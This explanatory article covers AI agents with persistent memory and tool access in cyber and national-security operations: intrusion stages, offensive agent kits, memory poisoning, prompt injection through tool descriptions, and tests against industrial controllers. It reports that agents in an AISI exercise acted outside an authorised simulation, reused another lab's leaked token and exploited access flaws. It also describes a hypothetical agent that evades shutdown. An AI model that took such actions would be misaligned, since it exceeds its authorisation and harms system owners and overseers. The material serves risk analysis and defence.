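# AI agents with persistent memory and tool access in cyber and national-security operations

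## AI agents, network intrusions and degrees of autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent continues until it reaches a goal, gives up or hits a limit its owner has set. An agent with persistent memory (information kept between sessions) and tool access (connections to programs and live systems) can take on long jobs and change things outside itself. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use agents to break into computer networks, and defenders use agents too.

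People were automating network intrusions long before language models existed. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs found and attacked software flaws without human help. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), dates the main change to 2020 and after, when models learned to pick up a new task from a few examples, look up stored text while they worked, and call other programs. Earlier agents followed rules that programmers wrote in advance and adapted poorly to anything those rules did not cover.

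Heckel (2024) cautions in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge thesis, that attackers already had worms, botnets (large groups of hijacked machines), ransomware for hire and pirated copies of commercial hacking tools. The question is therefore how agents change the number and quality of attacks, given how much of the work other tools had already automated.

### One turn of the loop

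Suppose a fictional company, Fennick Ferries, hires a security tester, who gives an AI agent the modest task of finding out which of the company's computers a stranger on the internet can reach.

At the start of each turn, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, combines the standing instructions, the task, a description of each tool and a record of the steps so far into a single text. The model reads this text and writes a reply that names an action, such as a call to a scanning program with the company's web address as its input. Nothing has happened on any network yet, because the model outputs only text. The scaffold finds the call in the reply, checks it against any permissions the owner has set, runs the scanner and adds the scanner's output to the text. In the next turn, the model reads the longer text, which now shows that four machines answered. Heckel's test agents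 used a common version of this loop called ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action.

The model is only one part of the agent. Xu and colleagues criticize most security research for still studying the model without the system around it. The criticism is fair because the same model can do far more damage with a scanner and a stolen password than with a search box.

The text cannot grow without end. A model can take into account only a limited amount at one moment, its context window, and security tools produce a great deal of output. When the window fills, the scaffold has to shorten or drop older material. An agent may then repeat a step that failed an hour ago, or lose track of a machine it had already examined, unless the scaffold has saved the facts somewhere outside the window. (Persistent memory comes in several kinds, and all of them help with this difficulty.)

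A scaffold can also start helper agents, each with a narrow task and its own context window, so that the main agent receives a few lines of findings instead of pages of raw output. ARTEX, a network security testing kit published in July 2026 under the pseudonym Autumn-27, has this design. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by security researchers at Cisco Talos, part of the network company Cisco, describes how it works. An operator supplies a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents perform them with security tools, and the framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph, a map of linked facts. The operator has little to do once a task has begun. ARTEX also works with models from different developers, so an operator can switch to a better model when one appears without changing the rest of the kit.

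### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does there. In another Fennick Ferries example, an intruder wants the company's unpublished bid for a new island route.

The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines face the internet, what software they run, and who works at the company. One of the machines runs an old version of a file-sharing program.

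That old version has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the makers never meant to allow. A vulnerability by itself is only a weakness. To get in, the intruder needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The maker of the program has meanwhile released a patch, a corrected version that removes the flaw, but Fennick's one technician has been on holiday for three weeks and nobody has installed it. So the exploit works, and the intruder has entry to one machine. (Had the maker not known of the flaw, there would have been no patch to install, and the technician's holiday would have made no difference.)

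The file-sharing machine holds credentials but not the bid. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are, and one of those on this machine is the key of a nightly backup program. An account, key or token that belongs to a program rather than a person is called a non-human identity. The backup program has access to nearly everything because it has to copy nearly everything. The intruder can use its key to log in to other machines as though the visit were routine, and finds the bid on the third machine. Security specialists call this movement between machines lateral movement.

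The intruder's next step depends on the purpose. If the intruder copies the bid to a computer outside the company (exfiltration) and leaves everything running, this is espionage. If the intruder wipes the booking system or jams the boarding gates, it is sabotage. Criminals often combine elements of both by stealing data, locking the originals and demanding a ransom. To Fennick, the cases look much the same until the last step, because a spy and a saboteur need the same entry, credentials and route through the network.

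Real intruders move back and forth between the stages. After obtaining a new password, they return to reconnaissance, now from inside the network, and when a route is blocked, they look for another entry. Agents differ most from fixed programs in this respect, because they can use each result to choose the next step.

Agents have not changed the stages of an intrusion. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that attackers with AI agents use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once. This is still a serious change for a company like Fennick. The technician's three weeks were always a risk, but a small firm could hope to avoid attack while intruders had to spend their own hours on each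 target. It has less reason to hope so when an agent can try every firm that runs the old program.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Writers on the subject use "autonomous" for very different arrangements. The table separates them by what is left for people to do.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Answers questions, drafts code or messages, explains results | Plan the operation and carry it out |
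| Delegated | Carries out most of the steps | Choose the targets and approve the key decisions |
| Autonomous | Plans the operation and carries out every step | State a goal at the start |

A key decision is one that is hard to reverse or that changes the nature of the operation, such as using an exploit on a live system, entering another network, copying data out, or destroying something.

An operation counts as autonomous here only if something in it makes plans and revises them in response to what it finds. Running without human help is not enough, so the Morris worm does not belong in the table. Its author had fixed its methods in advance, and it had no other way into a machine where none of them worked.

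Penetration-testing tools are harder to classify because the same tool can be used with different degrees of AI autonomy. Penetration testing means breaking into a client's network, with the client's consent, to find the weak points before someone else does. A traditional tool offers a library of ready exploits, and a person picks one and launches it. This involves no AI, so no degree of AI autonomy applies. If a model reads the scan results and suggests what to try, the operation is assisted. If the model runs the tool itself but pauses for approval before each exploit, the operation is delegated. If the model also makes the plan and no longer pauses for approval, the operation is autonomous. The degree of autonomy therefore depends on how people run a particular operation, and a product's name or advertising is little help in determining it.

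In Heckel's 2024 experiments, several language models could already use a standard exploitation framework against practice machines from HackTheBox, a training platform for hackers. Models that anyone could download did about as well as a leading proprietary one. The machines were easy and their flaws already public, so the result is little evidence of how the models would perform against defended networks, but those models are also more than two years old.

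An operation is autonomous when a person gives the agent one written goal, such as "obtain the Fennick bid", and nobody approves anything after that. The person has chosen the target, but the agent works out for itself how to get in, whose credentials to take and when to copy the file. The classification depends on who makes these later decisions. If a human-written goal were enough to make an operation delegated, almost nothing would count as autonomous, since nearly every attack begins with a person who wants something. The same agent would be running a delegated operation if the scaffold required the operator's approval before any data left the company.

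The bottom row covers a wide range of autonomy. An agent told to "make money" that chooses a ferry company as its target by itself has much more discretion than one given a named victim and a named file. An agent may also be autonomous in only one stage, such as reconnaissance, while people handle everything that follows. Calling the whole intrusion autonomous would then be misleading.

Speed is a poor guide to an operation's degree of autonomy. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts a case from Google's threat analysts in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource and then to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. A person could have approved a dozen key decisions in that time, so the speed alone cannot place the operation in the delegated or the autonomous row.

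### Frameworks in use and the hypothetical HACCA

An agentic offensive framework, or AOF, is a software kit that uses language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. Google used the term in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) at the end of October, and CISA adopted it a month later, naming ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. By then CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such kits at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It would not tell the reporter Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had reached (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

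CISA's definition calls the agents in these kits "super intelligence (SI) agents", which can mislead. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, reports, websites and other non-statutory documents (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order gives the new term the existing US legal meaning of "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people define. Usage is uneven, and some agency pages mix both terms. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In a federal notice of late 2026, "SI agent" means an ordinary AI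 agent and does not indicate how capable it is.

Several of these kits began as tools for legitimate testing, which makes them hard to withdraw. The security company ThreatBook ended the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent copies are still publicly available (The Hacker News, *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI*, 2026). Cisco Talos found more than 700 running copies of PentAGI reachable from the internet. That number measures how widely the kit has spread, not how many attackers use it, because copies run by testers and attackers look the same from outside.

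A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) is a hypothetical agent that could run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would need to be skilled at breaking into networks and staying hidden. It would also need to keep the operation running by setting up the machines it runs on, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating many copies of itself and avoiding shutdown. To qualify, an agent would have to at least match what about ten experienced hackers could do in several months with a budget of up to $1 million.

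Accounts differ somewhat on how much of this present-day kits do by themselves. Cisco Talos has seen "full automation of the attack chain", but it also expects lateral movement and data theft without human direction to be the likely next development, so "full" can hardly cover every stage described above. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) summarises a notice in which the FBI goes further, reporting that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 to automate multiple phases, from reconnaissance to the removal of data. Attackers could automate many phases and still have a person check in between them.

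Even by the FBI's broader description, ARTEX is not a HACCA. Someone has to install it, connect it to a model and give it a target. It does not include software for keeping control of compromised machines, and operators have run separate tools for that. Cisco Talos estimates that ARTEX speeds up work that might have taken a skilled team hours or days. To qualify as a HACCA, it would have to do work that would take such a team months, against capable defenders who are looking for it.

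However, some of the missing parts are already for sale. Hephaestus, another kit that Cisco Talos examined, uses outside services that supply leaked passwords, crack encrypted ones and route traffic through other people's home connections. An operator can install it with a single script and direct it from a messaging app. But Hephaestus still needs an operator, and a HACCA would have to find, pay for and replace such services without one.

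## Persistent memory: what it adds to an agent

Stealing the Fennick bid could take an agent hundreds of turns over several days, which is more than any context window holds well. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores outside its context window and can retrieve in a later session. A session is one continuous run of the loop. An agent with persistent memory that finds the backup program's key on Monday can still use it on Thursday. Without persistent memory, the agent would begin every session with only its standing instructions and whatever the operator pastes in.

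*Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, describes an early version of the arrangement in MemGPT, a system that borrowed the idea from operating systems. The model sees a small working area and calls functions to move text between it and a larger store outside.

### What does and does not count as memory

A longer context window only partly substitutes for persistent memory. Some models now accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the window still empties when the session ends, and models use it badly when it is full. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy falling from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% at 80%. Models especially tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated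 penetration testing, this hurts intruders and testers more than most users because a late step often depends on a small detail the agent found near the start.

Training also leaves lasting traces in the model's parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) counts these as the most persistent kind of memory and the hardest to update or audit. During an intrusion, an agent can delete a stored note about Fennick's backup key in one turn, but nobody can find and delete the same information in a model's parameters. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) suggests another difference. It compared robot controllers that looked up past experience during a task with controllers that did not, including one with the experience built in beforehand. Of 100 episodes, 29 succeeded only with lookup. The built-in experience gave one useful correction at the start,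 while lookup gave a new one every round.

Nearly all scaffolds can log what an agent did, but a log that is never read back has no effect on what the agent does next. It becomes memory only when some mechanism puts the relevant lines in the model's context as it chooses an action.

### Events, facts and procedures

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes three terms that researchers borrow from psychology for what agents store. Episodic memory records events, such as the agent's failed attempt on the mail server on Tuesday. Semantic memory holds facts, such as which machines accept the backup key. Procedural memory holds methods, such as a tested routine for picking out machines worth a second look from a long scan result.

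The three kinds of memory differ in how long they stay useful and how many targets they apply to. A fact about Fennick's network is useless against any other company and may be out of date within a week. A good procedure works against every firm that runs the same software. An operator who attacks many targets therefore gains most from procedures, while one who wants a single well-defended target gains most from facts and events.

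Real systems mix them. PentestGPT, a penetration-testing assistant from 2024, kept a "task tree" of what it had tried, what it had found and what to look at next. It beat simpler set-ups, but according to *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), even with this record it lost track of things in long sessions and favoured whatever it had seen most recently.

### The memory cycle

The first stage is writing to memory. After a step, the model or the scaffold selects what to keep from the tool's output, which may be one line in several thousand. PentestGPT v2, built by Deng and colleagues, files each fact under one of five headings (hosts, services, credentials, sessions, vulnerabilities), with the time and a link to the step that produced it.

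Retrieval happens later, before the model chooses an action. If the agent is about to work on Fennick's third machine, the scaffold looks up entries about that machine and adds them to the model's input. To find them, the scaffold may match exact fields, search for words, or search for passages with a similar meaning. PentestGPT v2 also adds the steps that led to the current point and short summaries of other routes being explored, but leaves out the rest of the history.

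The agent then has to update its memory. If a stored entry lists the backup key as valid on the third machine but the login fails, the agent should correct the entry or at least mark it as doubtful. Otherwise, it will try the same login again tomorrow. The agent may also merge several entries into one.

Discarding is the last part of the cycle and the easiest to neglect. Old entries take up space and cost money to process, and the system may retrieve them instead of good ones. It can delete them, compress them into a summary, or move them to an archive that it searches only on request.

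### Autonomous Adversary

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor built a framework that follows this cycle closely. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on an isolated practice network of Windows machines. A planner model proposes a task, a program carries out the commands, and a second copy of the same model judges from the output whether the task succeeded. The planner then adds new information to its memory, such as a machine's name or a working route into it, and uses the updated memory to decide whether to continue, try again or stop. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) describes this memory update as extracting information after each execution and adding it to a knowledge base.

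In the fully autonomous mode, the agent receives only an objective and whatever it can see from its first machine. It surveys the network in several rounds, each producing a separate map of machines, accounts and the connections between them. Ordinary code then merges the maps. It detects when two rounds have labelled the same machine differently, combines the details, and keeps what the agent observed over what it inferred, which is a sensible guard against guesswork. The rule for confidence seems weaker because the code keeps the higher figure when two rounds differ, so a later round cannot lower it even if the agent has good reason for doubt.

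A model can also act against its memory store even when the store is carefully maintained. In one run, the judge had marked the tasks of obtaining privileged credentials as unmet, but the agent proceeded as if it had them. It reused an old administrator password on a new machine, where the password was invalid, and did not reach its goal. In other runs, agents repeated steps and did not reliably use earlier results. These runs used models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

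### Hermes

Hermes, an open-source agent from the company Nous Research, is a general assistant that people install on their own machine or a rented server and use through a terminal or a messaging app. It can run as a persistent service, and on some cloud hosts its working environment hibernates between uses and resumes with its state intact.

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, part of the Hermes manual, describes two small files of notes. One holds up to 2,200 characters, typically 8 to 15 entries, on the agent's surroundings and the lessons it has learned. The other holds up to 1,375 characters about the user. The scaffold copies both files into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. A note the agent writes during a session is saved to disk at once but enters the instructions only at the next session. When a file is full, the agent gets an error and must shorten or remove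 entries to make room.

Besides the few facts in its notes, which are always in view, the agent has an archive of every past session that it can search by keyword in about 20 milliseconds. Hermes also writes reusable procedures called skills. By default, according to Nous Research's *Curator*, the maintenance program labels the skills it manages as stale after 14 days without use and archives them after 30, but never deletes them automatically.

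Designers of agent memory have to allow for mistakes models make when saving or editing it. According to the manual, small models in particular often reply that they will remember something but never call the function that saves it. Nous Research also withdrew an earlier "replace" action because models used it to correct one detail and wiped out the other facts in the same entry.

### Experiments that take memory away

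Researchers usually measure a component's effect with an ablation, in which they remove the component, or add it last, and compare the results. Deng and colleagues added memory to a version of PentestGPT v2 that already had good tools and a planner, and kept the model the same.

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 104 web security challenges | 77% | 85% |
| 13 practice machines | 11 | 12 |
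| Practice company network of 5 machines | 3 | 4 |

The gain on the web challenges is well outside the variation of two or three points between trials, but the gain of one practice machine is not clearly outside it. On the company network, the researchers attribute the extra machine to credentials that the agent kept from earlier stages. This fits their analysis of 200 failed runs by older systems, where 18% of the failures came from forgetting something found earlier. The web result is harder to interpret because those challenges usually take only one to three exploitation steps, which leaves little to forget. The memory component also decides what goes into the model's prompt on each turn, so some of the eight points may come from shorter, cleaner prompts.

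Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, tested a different arrangement, in which several agents running open-weight models try different routes in parallel and share a store of verified facts, dead ends and reusable pieces of work. Their ablations showed that the main parts of the design, including the store, can substantially improve results. The store gives every agent immediate access to the others' findings and keeps them from repeating failed attempts. An agent that cannot recall those failures can still succeed eventually, but it repeats them, which matters little in a test and may matter a great deal on a monitored network.

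All of this concerns memory within one job. Deng and colleagues say that their design does not provide continuity across sessions and that campaigns of several weeks are beyond the models they tested. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests experience carried from one job to the next by giving a team of agents a long-term store of vulnerability patterns, general strategies and specific technical actions. Ablations found that memory, feedback from running the code and structured exchanges between the agents were all critical to the results, and the system kept improving as its store grew. Past experience probably helps more on a benchmark, which contains many problems of the same type, than it would against a string of unrelated companies.

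Reading stored procedures can help an agent succeed, but it may also slow the agent down. In a small capture-the-flag test (a contest in which finding a hidden string proves success), *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) varied the written guidance an agent received, with three trials per challenge. On a puzzle that required measuring response times, only agents with attack templates succeeded, because the others went straight to a method that could not work. Yet among successful runs, agents with the least guidance were the fastest, averaging 8.7 minutes. They may have solved easier challenges. Another plausible explanation is that guidance helps a model that lacks the right idea but delays one that already has it.

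An agent can also seem to have forgotten information that it never found. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where they had to find a value, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed often, but in many of those runs it had never found the value. In a test on 92 versions of the task, a hint about telling the network services apart raised the share of runs in which it found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%. The same hint lowered that share for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and more of that model's failures came after it had found the value. A low success rate on a long task is therefore weak evidence of a memory problem, and a diagnosis for one model may not hold for its successor.

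### Why saved progress matters so much

Even an imperfect memory could change what an agent can attempt. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing a 500-step job is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Making five complete attempts, each from the beginning, raises that chance only to about 3%.

Suppose the same 500-step job is divided into ten stages of 50 steps, and the agent saves its results after each stage and can try each stage up to five times. One attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.605. All five attempts fail with probability 0.395^5, just under 1%. The agent therefore completes a given stage about 99% of the time, and all ten about 91% of the time. Its chance of success at each step is still 99%, but it now loses at most 50 steps of work to a mistake instead of 500.

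The 91% chance of finishing depends on the agent noticing its failures, and agents are poor at this. In Autonomous Adversary, the judging model sometimes accepted the creation of a file or the start of a process as proof that a program was working. Lohrasbi and colleagues had another model grade how cautious the judge's explanations were. Explanations for failure verdicts scored 0.92, while those for success verdicts scored 0.70. These scores don't measure how many failures the judge missed, and the researchers had no human labels to measure that. If the check passed one failed attempt in ten and each false result ruined all the work that depended on it, the chance of finishing would fall from 91% to 50%.

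Five attempts also give their full benefit only if they are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the next more likely. Mamun and colleagues observed an agent fail a single credential task 15 times, using about 260,000 tokens. In the harder of two scenarios, Lohrasbi and colleagues had five AI judges review four runs in which the agent followed an expert's plan. In all 20 judgments, the judges found no meaningful change of approach after failure, and the result was the same when the agents wrote their own plans. In a counterexample from the easier scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped a failing method, found another and reached the goal. If each stage has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle that no retry will overcome, the 91% falls to 54%.

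Finally, the calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. The job above involves about six failed attempts on average, and on a defended network each could raise an alarm. If one failed attempt in ten gets the agent permanently removed from the network, the chance of finishing is again 50%. The practice network in the Canadian experiments had no active defender, so those experiments cannot show how often a failed attempt would get an agent removed.

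### What memory costs

The 91% also depends on whatever the agent saved still being true when the agent retrieves it. A note can preserve a password but not the login session it opened, and Fennick's technician may return from holiday and change every key. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of how an agent should use its history after a fact or a permission has changed. Rechecking every entry before use guards against outdated information, but it is slow, and each check gives defenders another chance to discover an intruder.

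False entries do more harm than missing ones because the agent bases later steps on them. Some are the agent's own errors, such as a guess it stored as a fact. Others are planted by outsiders, an attack called memory poisoning. Retrieval also adds errors. A keyword search for "backup key" will miss an entry that lists it as the "nightly service token", while a search by meaning may return the key to a different machine with a similar name.

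Keeping everything in memory makes this worse. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested agents in 100 long scenarios with 1,118 memory entries, 409 of them deliberately poisoned. Agents that always had their whole history in view did worst on nearly every security measure. Those that scored entries and retrieved only the relevant ones were the most resistant and completed the most tasks, though only 57.5%. An agent can even do worse with memory than without it. In the robotics study *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), keeping old records between attempts cut one trained memory system's success rate from 18.4% to 10.2%.

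An agent's memory can also become evidence against the criminal or spy who uses it. The Hermes archive holds the actual messages of every session, and a separate ledger records each change to a skill, usually with enough of the old content to restore one that the agent has deleted. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* points out that the databases commonly used for search by meaning often only mark an entry as deleted and remove it later in a computationally intensive clean-up. Investigators who get hold of the machine might recover the list of targets, the stolen credentials and a dated account of every failed attempt, which is more than most human intruders write down. A careful operator can encrypt the store or wipe it often, but wiping it also erases the saved progress that made it useful.

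### What a defender can remember

A defending agent can more easily keep its memory current because it can legitimately inspect its own network every day. Suppose Fennick's agent records over several months that the backup key logs in at two each morning, always from the same machine, and accesses the servers in the same order. The key then appears at three in the afternoon on the file-sharing machine. Even if every login is valid, the agent can tell from its records that something is wrong, whereas an agent without memory would see only the valid logins.

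Memory of past incidents helps in a similar way. If someone tried a particular route last spring, the agent can recognise its early steps and need not work out again which machines the technician had to isolate or which alarm came from a faulty printer. Attacking agents may also be fairly recognisable. Mamun and colleagues note that their agents left traces, such as repeated script execution and attempts to read stored credentials, of types that standard monitoring tools already record, but they did not measure how many would have set off an alert.

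The accuracy of the defender's picture of normal behaviour depends on the period it comes from. If the intruder was already inside Fennick's network when the agent began taking notes, those notes will record the three o'clock login as normal.

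## Tool access and the power to change real systems

An agent that remembers the key of Fennick's backup program still needs a tool to present it to a machine. A tool is a connection through which the agent can run a program or call a service. Whether the machine accepts the key depends on permission, which is what a given account may do on a given system.

### Knowledge, tools and permission

Some tests measure little besides knowledge, so they do not show whether a model could carry out an attack on a real system. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2% of attempts, and the best foreign open-weight model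 in 36.2%.

Tools can matter as much as the choice of model. When the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, or scaffold, then closed the gap, so the other models had apparently lacked support more than knowledge. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) argues that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system of "model + harness + tools + autonomy". Permissions belong on that list too, because the same system can do far more damage with an administrator's login than with a guest's.

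The actions that software permits often differ from those its owner means to permit. In one exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but they had open internet access that did not enforce this limit. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and one of OpenAI's models took actions outside the simulation.

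A skilled model can also find permissions that nobody knew they had granted. When AISI had models examine its own live systems, several of them found and exploited critical flaws, including badly configured access controls. The most capable models combined flaws to reach data they were not authorized to see.

### From a request to an effect

Suppose Fennick's technician asks an agent to cancel a duplicate booking. The model writes a structured request containing the booking number. The scaffold adds a credential, which the model may never see, and sends both to the booking system. The booking system checks that the credential belongs to an account that may cancel bookings, then cancels this one. It has no way to check whether a person or a model chose the number, or why, so if the model copied the wrong number, the system would cancel the wrong booking.

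An agent's actuation is its power to change things outside itself. Fennick can limit it by leaving the cancellation tool out of the scaffold or by giving the agent's account fewer permissions in the booking system. The limit in the booking system is stronger because it still holds if the agent finds another way to send the request.

### Ways of connecting tools

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent with a service, so connecting ten agents to fifty services could take 500 connectors. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which each agent and each service needs only one connector, for a total of 60. Other large AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, adopted it in 2025.

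Under MCP, a program called a server connects the agent to the service. It sends the scaffold a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The scaffold puts this list in the model's context, passes the model's requests to the server, and returns the results. MCP standardises the format of these exchanges and includes an optional procedure for authorising access, but the owner still decides how much access to grant. The tool descriptions enter the model's context like any other text, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them that the agent follows as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection.

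A command line gives an agent much broader access. The agent can run almost any program on the machine, with all the rights of the account it is using. Nobody can list in advance everything it might do, as they could for a booking system with six functions.

Browser access lets an agent use websites built for people. *The Rise of AI Agents* (Wong and Saade, 2025) gives OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use as examples of agents that can navigate sites and fill in forms. The agent often works inside a session where the user has already logged in, so the site may treat its clicks as the user's own. Browser access is slower than a direct connection, but it works on sites that don't support MCP.

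Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider manage them through a cloud interface, which accepts requests to create, copy or delete machines. To delete a server in its office, Fennick would have to find the machine and wipe its disks. Deleting a cloud server takes one request, and an agent with a powerful enough credential could send that request for every server the company rents.

### Non-human identities

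An agent makes each of these requests under some identity. It may use its user's login or have its own non-human identity, as Fennick's backup program does. A separate identity is easier to restrict, and it lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the technician's. If the agent cancels 400 bookings at four in the morning under the technician's login, the records show only that the technician cancelled them.

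Non-human identities are often protected by a key alone, because a program cannot confirm a login on a phone. Many keys remain valid for months, several programs may share one, and the employee who created it may have left. In the AISI exercise, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

### OpenClaw and permissions granted for convenience

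OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and give it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Depending on what they connect, it can read and send their email, manage their calendar, change their files, operate a browser and run commands. It became extremely popular in early 2026, when more than 100,000 GitHub users marked it as a favourite. (That figure measures interest and not installations.)

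Each permission makes sense when the user grants it. A booking clerk at Fennick might connect OpenClaw to her mailbox to sort complaints, then to the company's shared files to look up timetables, and finally let it send replies without asking her. The agent can now read messages from strangers, open the unpublished bid, and send it to anyone, even if its model has no skill at hacking.

OpenClaw also works with models from different developers. If the clerk switches to a stronger model, it gets the permissions she chose for the weaker one. The stronger model should make fewer mistakes with her mail, but it can also do more with the same access. It may use narrow access to gain wider access, as some models did in AISI's own systems. Even a weak model can delete a mailbox in one step if it has access to everything, so Fennick cannot judge the risk from the model or the permissions alone.

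### Which effects can be undone

The damage from a mistake or an attack depends on what kind of change the agent makes and how far the consequences travel.

| Effect | Example at Fennick | Can anyone undo it? | How far it can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opening the unpublished bid | Not once a copy has left the company | To anyone who receives the copy |
| Altering | Changing fares | Usually, if someone notices and has the old version | To every customer and program that uses the new fares |
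| Deleting | Wiping the season's bookings | Only from a backup the agent could not reach | To every copy that updates automatically |
| Paying | Sending money to a false supplier | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Up to the limits on the account |
| Controlling equipment | Lowering a boarding ramp | The movement, but not an injury | To people nearby and services that depend on the ramp |

Read-only access can do lasting harm, although it looks like the mildest kind in the table and owners grant it freely. Once a rival has seen a bid, the leak can't be undone, and an agent that can read a file of passwords may soon be able to do everything else in the table. Altering data can be worse than deleting it because people notice missing bookings sooner than slightly wrong ones. By the time someone spots a wrong fare, the nightly backup may have replaced the last correct copy.

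### Office networks and industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks, railways and ports use industrial control systems to run physical equipment. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). Their core components are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that repeatedly read sensors, work out what their program requires, and send commands to pumps, valves or motors. Staff monitor and control the plant through supervisory software known as SCADA.

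Fennick can restart its mail server overnight, but a water company cannot easily shut off the water to test an update. Many operators lack staff and money, according to Sabin, so known weaknesses can go unfixed. Industrial equipment may also react badly to unexpected traffic, and even a failed attack can interrupt service. An agent that retries a step five times on an office network mainly risks discovery, but on a network that controls a pump, any of those attempts might stop the pump.

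Interference with physical processes can also fail in ways that changes to files do not. A controller may overwrite a false value on its next cycle, whereas a number changed in a database stays changed. Protective devices may shut the equipment down before it reaches a dangerous state.

### Tests on industrial systems

An intruder usually has to cross the office network to reach the controllers, which can be the harder part. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduced "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the IT sections. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. AISI's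 simulations are small, have no active defenders, and begin after the attacker has gained entry.

Booz Allen's October 2026 test used a more realistic plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robot arm in an isolated laboratory. In *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives when given only the network's boundaries. In one run, a model began operating inside the control zone little more than 16 minutes after breaking in. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

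The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own means of communication. One gateway already had open, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, presumably for convenience, so controlling the gateway meant controlling all 14. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models, and a local setting once blocked a remote motor start, but the models often found another route. Booz Allen sells security services and chose the objectives itself, so the eight-out-of-eight result may not reflect the success rate at plants in general.

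Moving an arm once is also easier than holding a process in a dangerous state. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) measured the difference with four commercial controllers, each connected in turn to four simulated processes involving tanks or heaters. Agents running on five models received the controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overfilling a tank. They had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. Each run allowed 100 actions and one hour, and an agent succeeded if it held the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

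| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Identified the controller's service | 191 |
| Read a valid value | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process used | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

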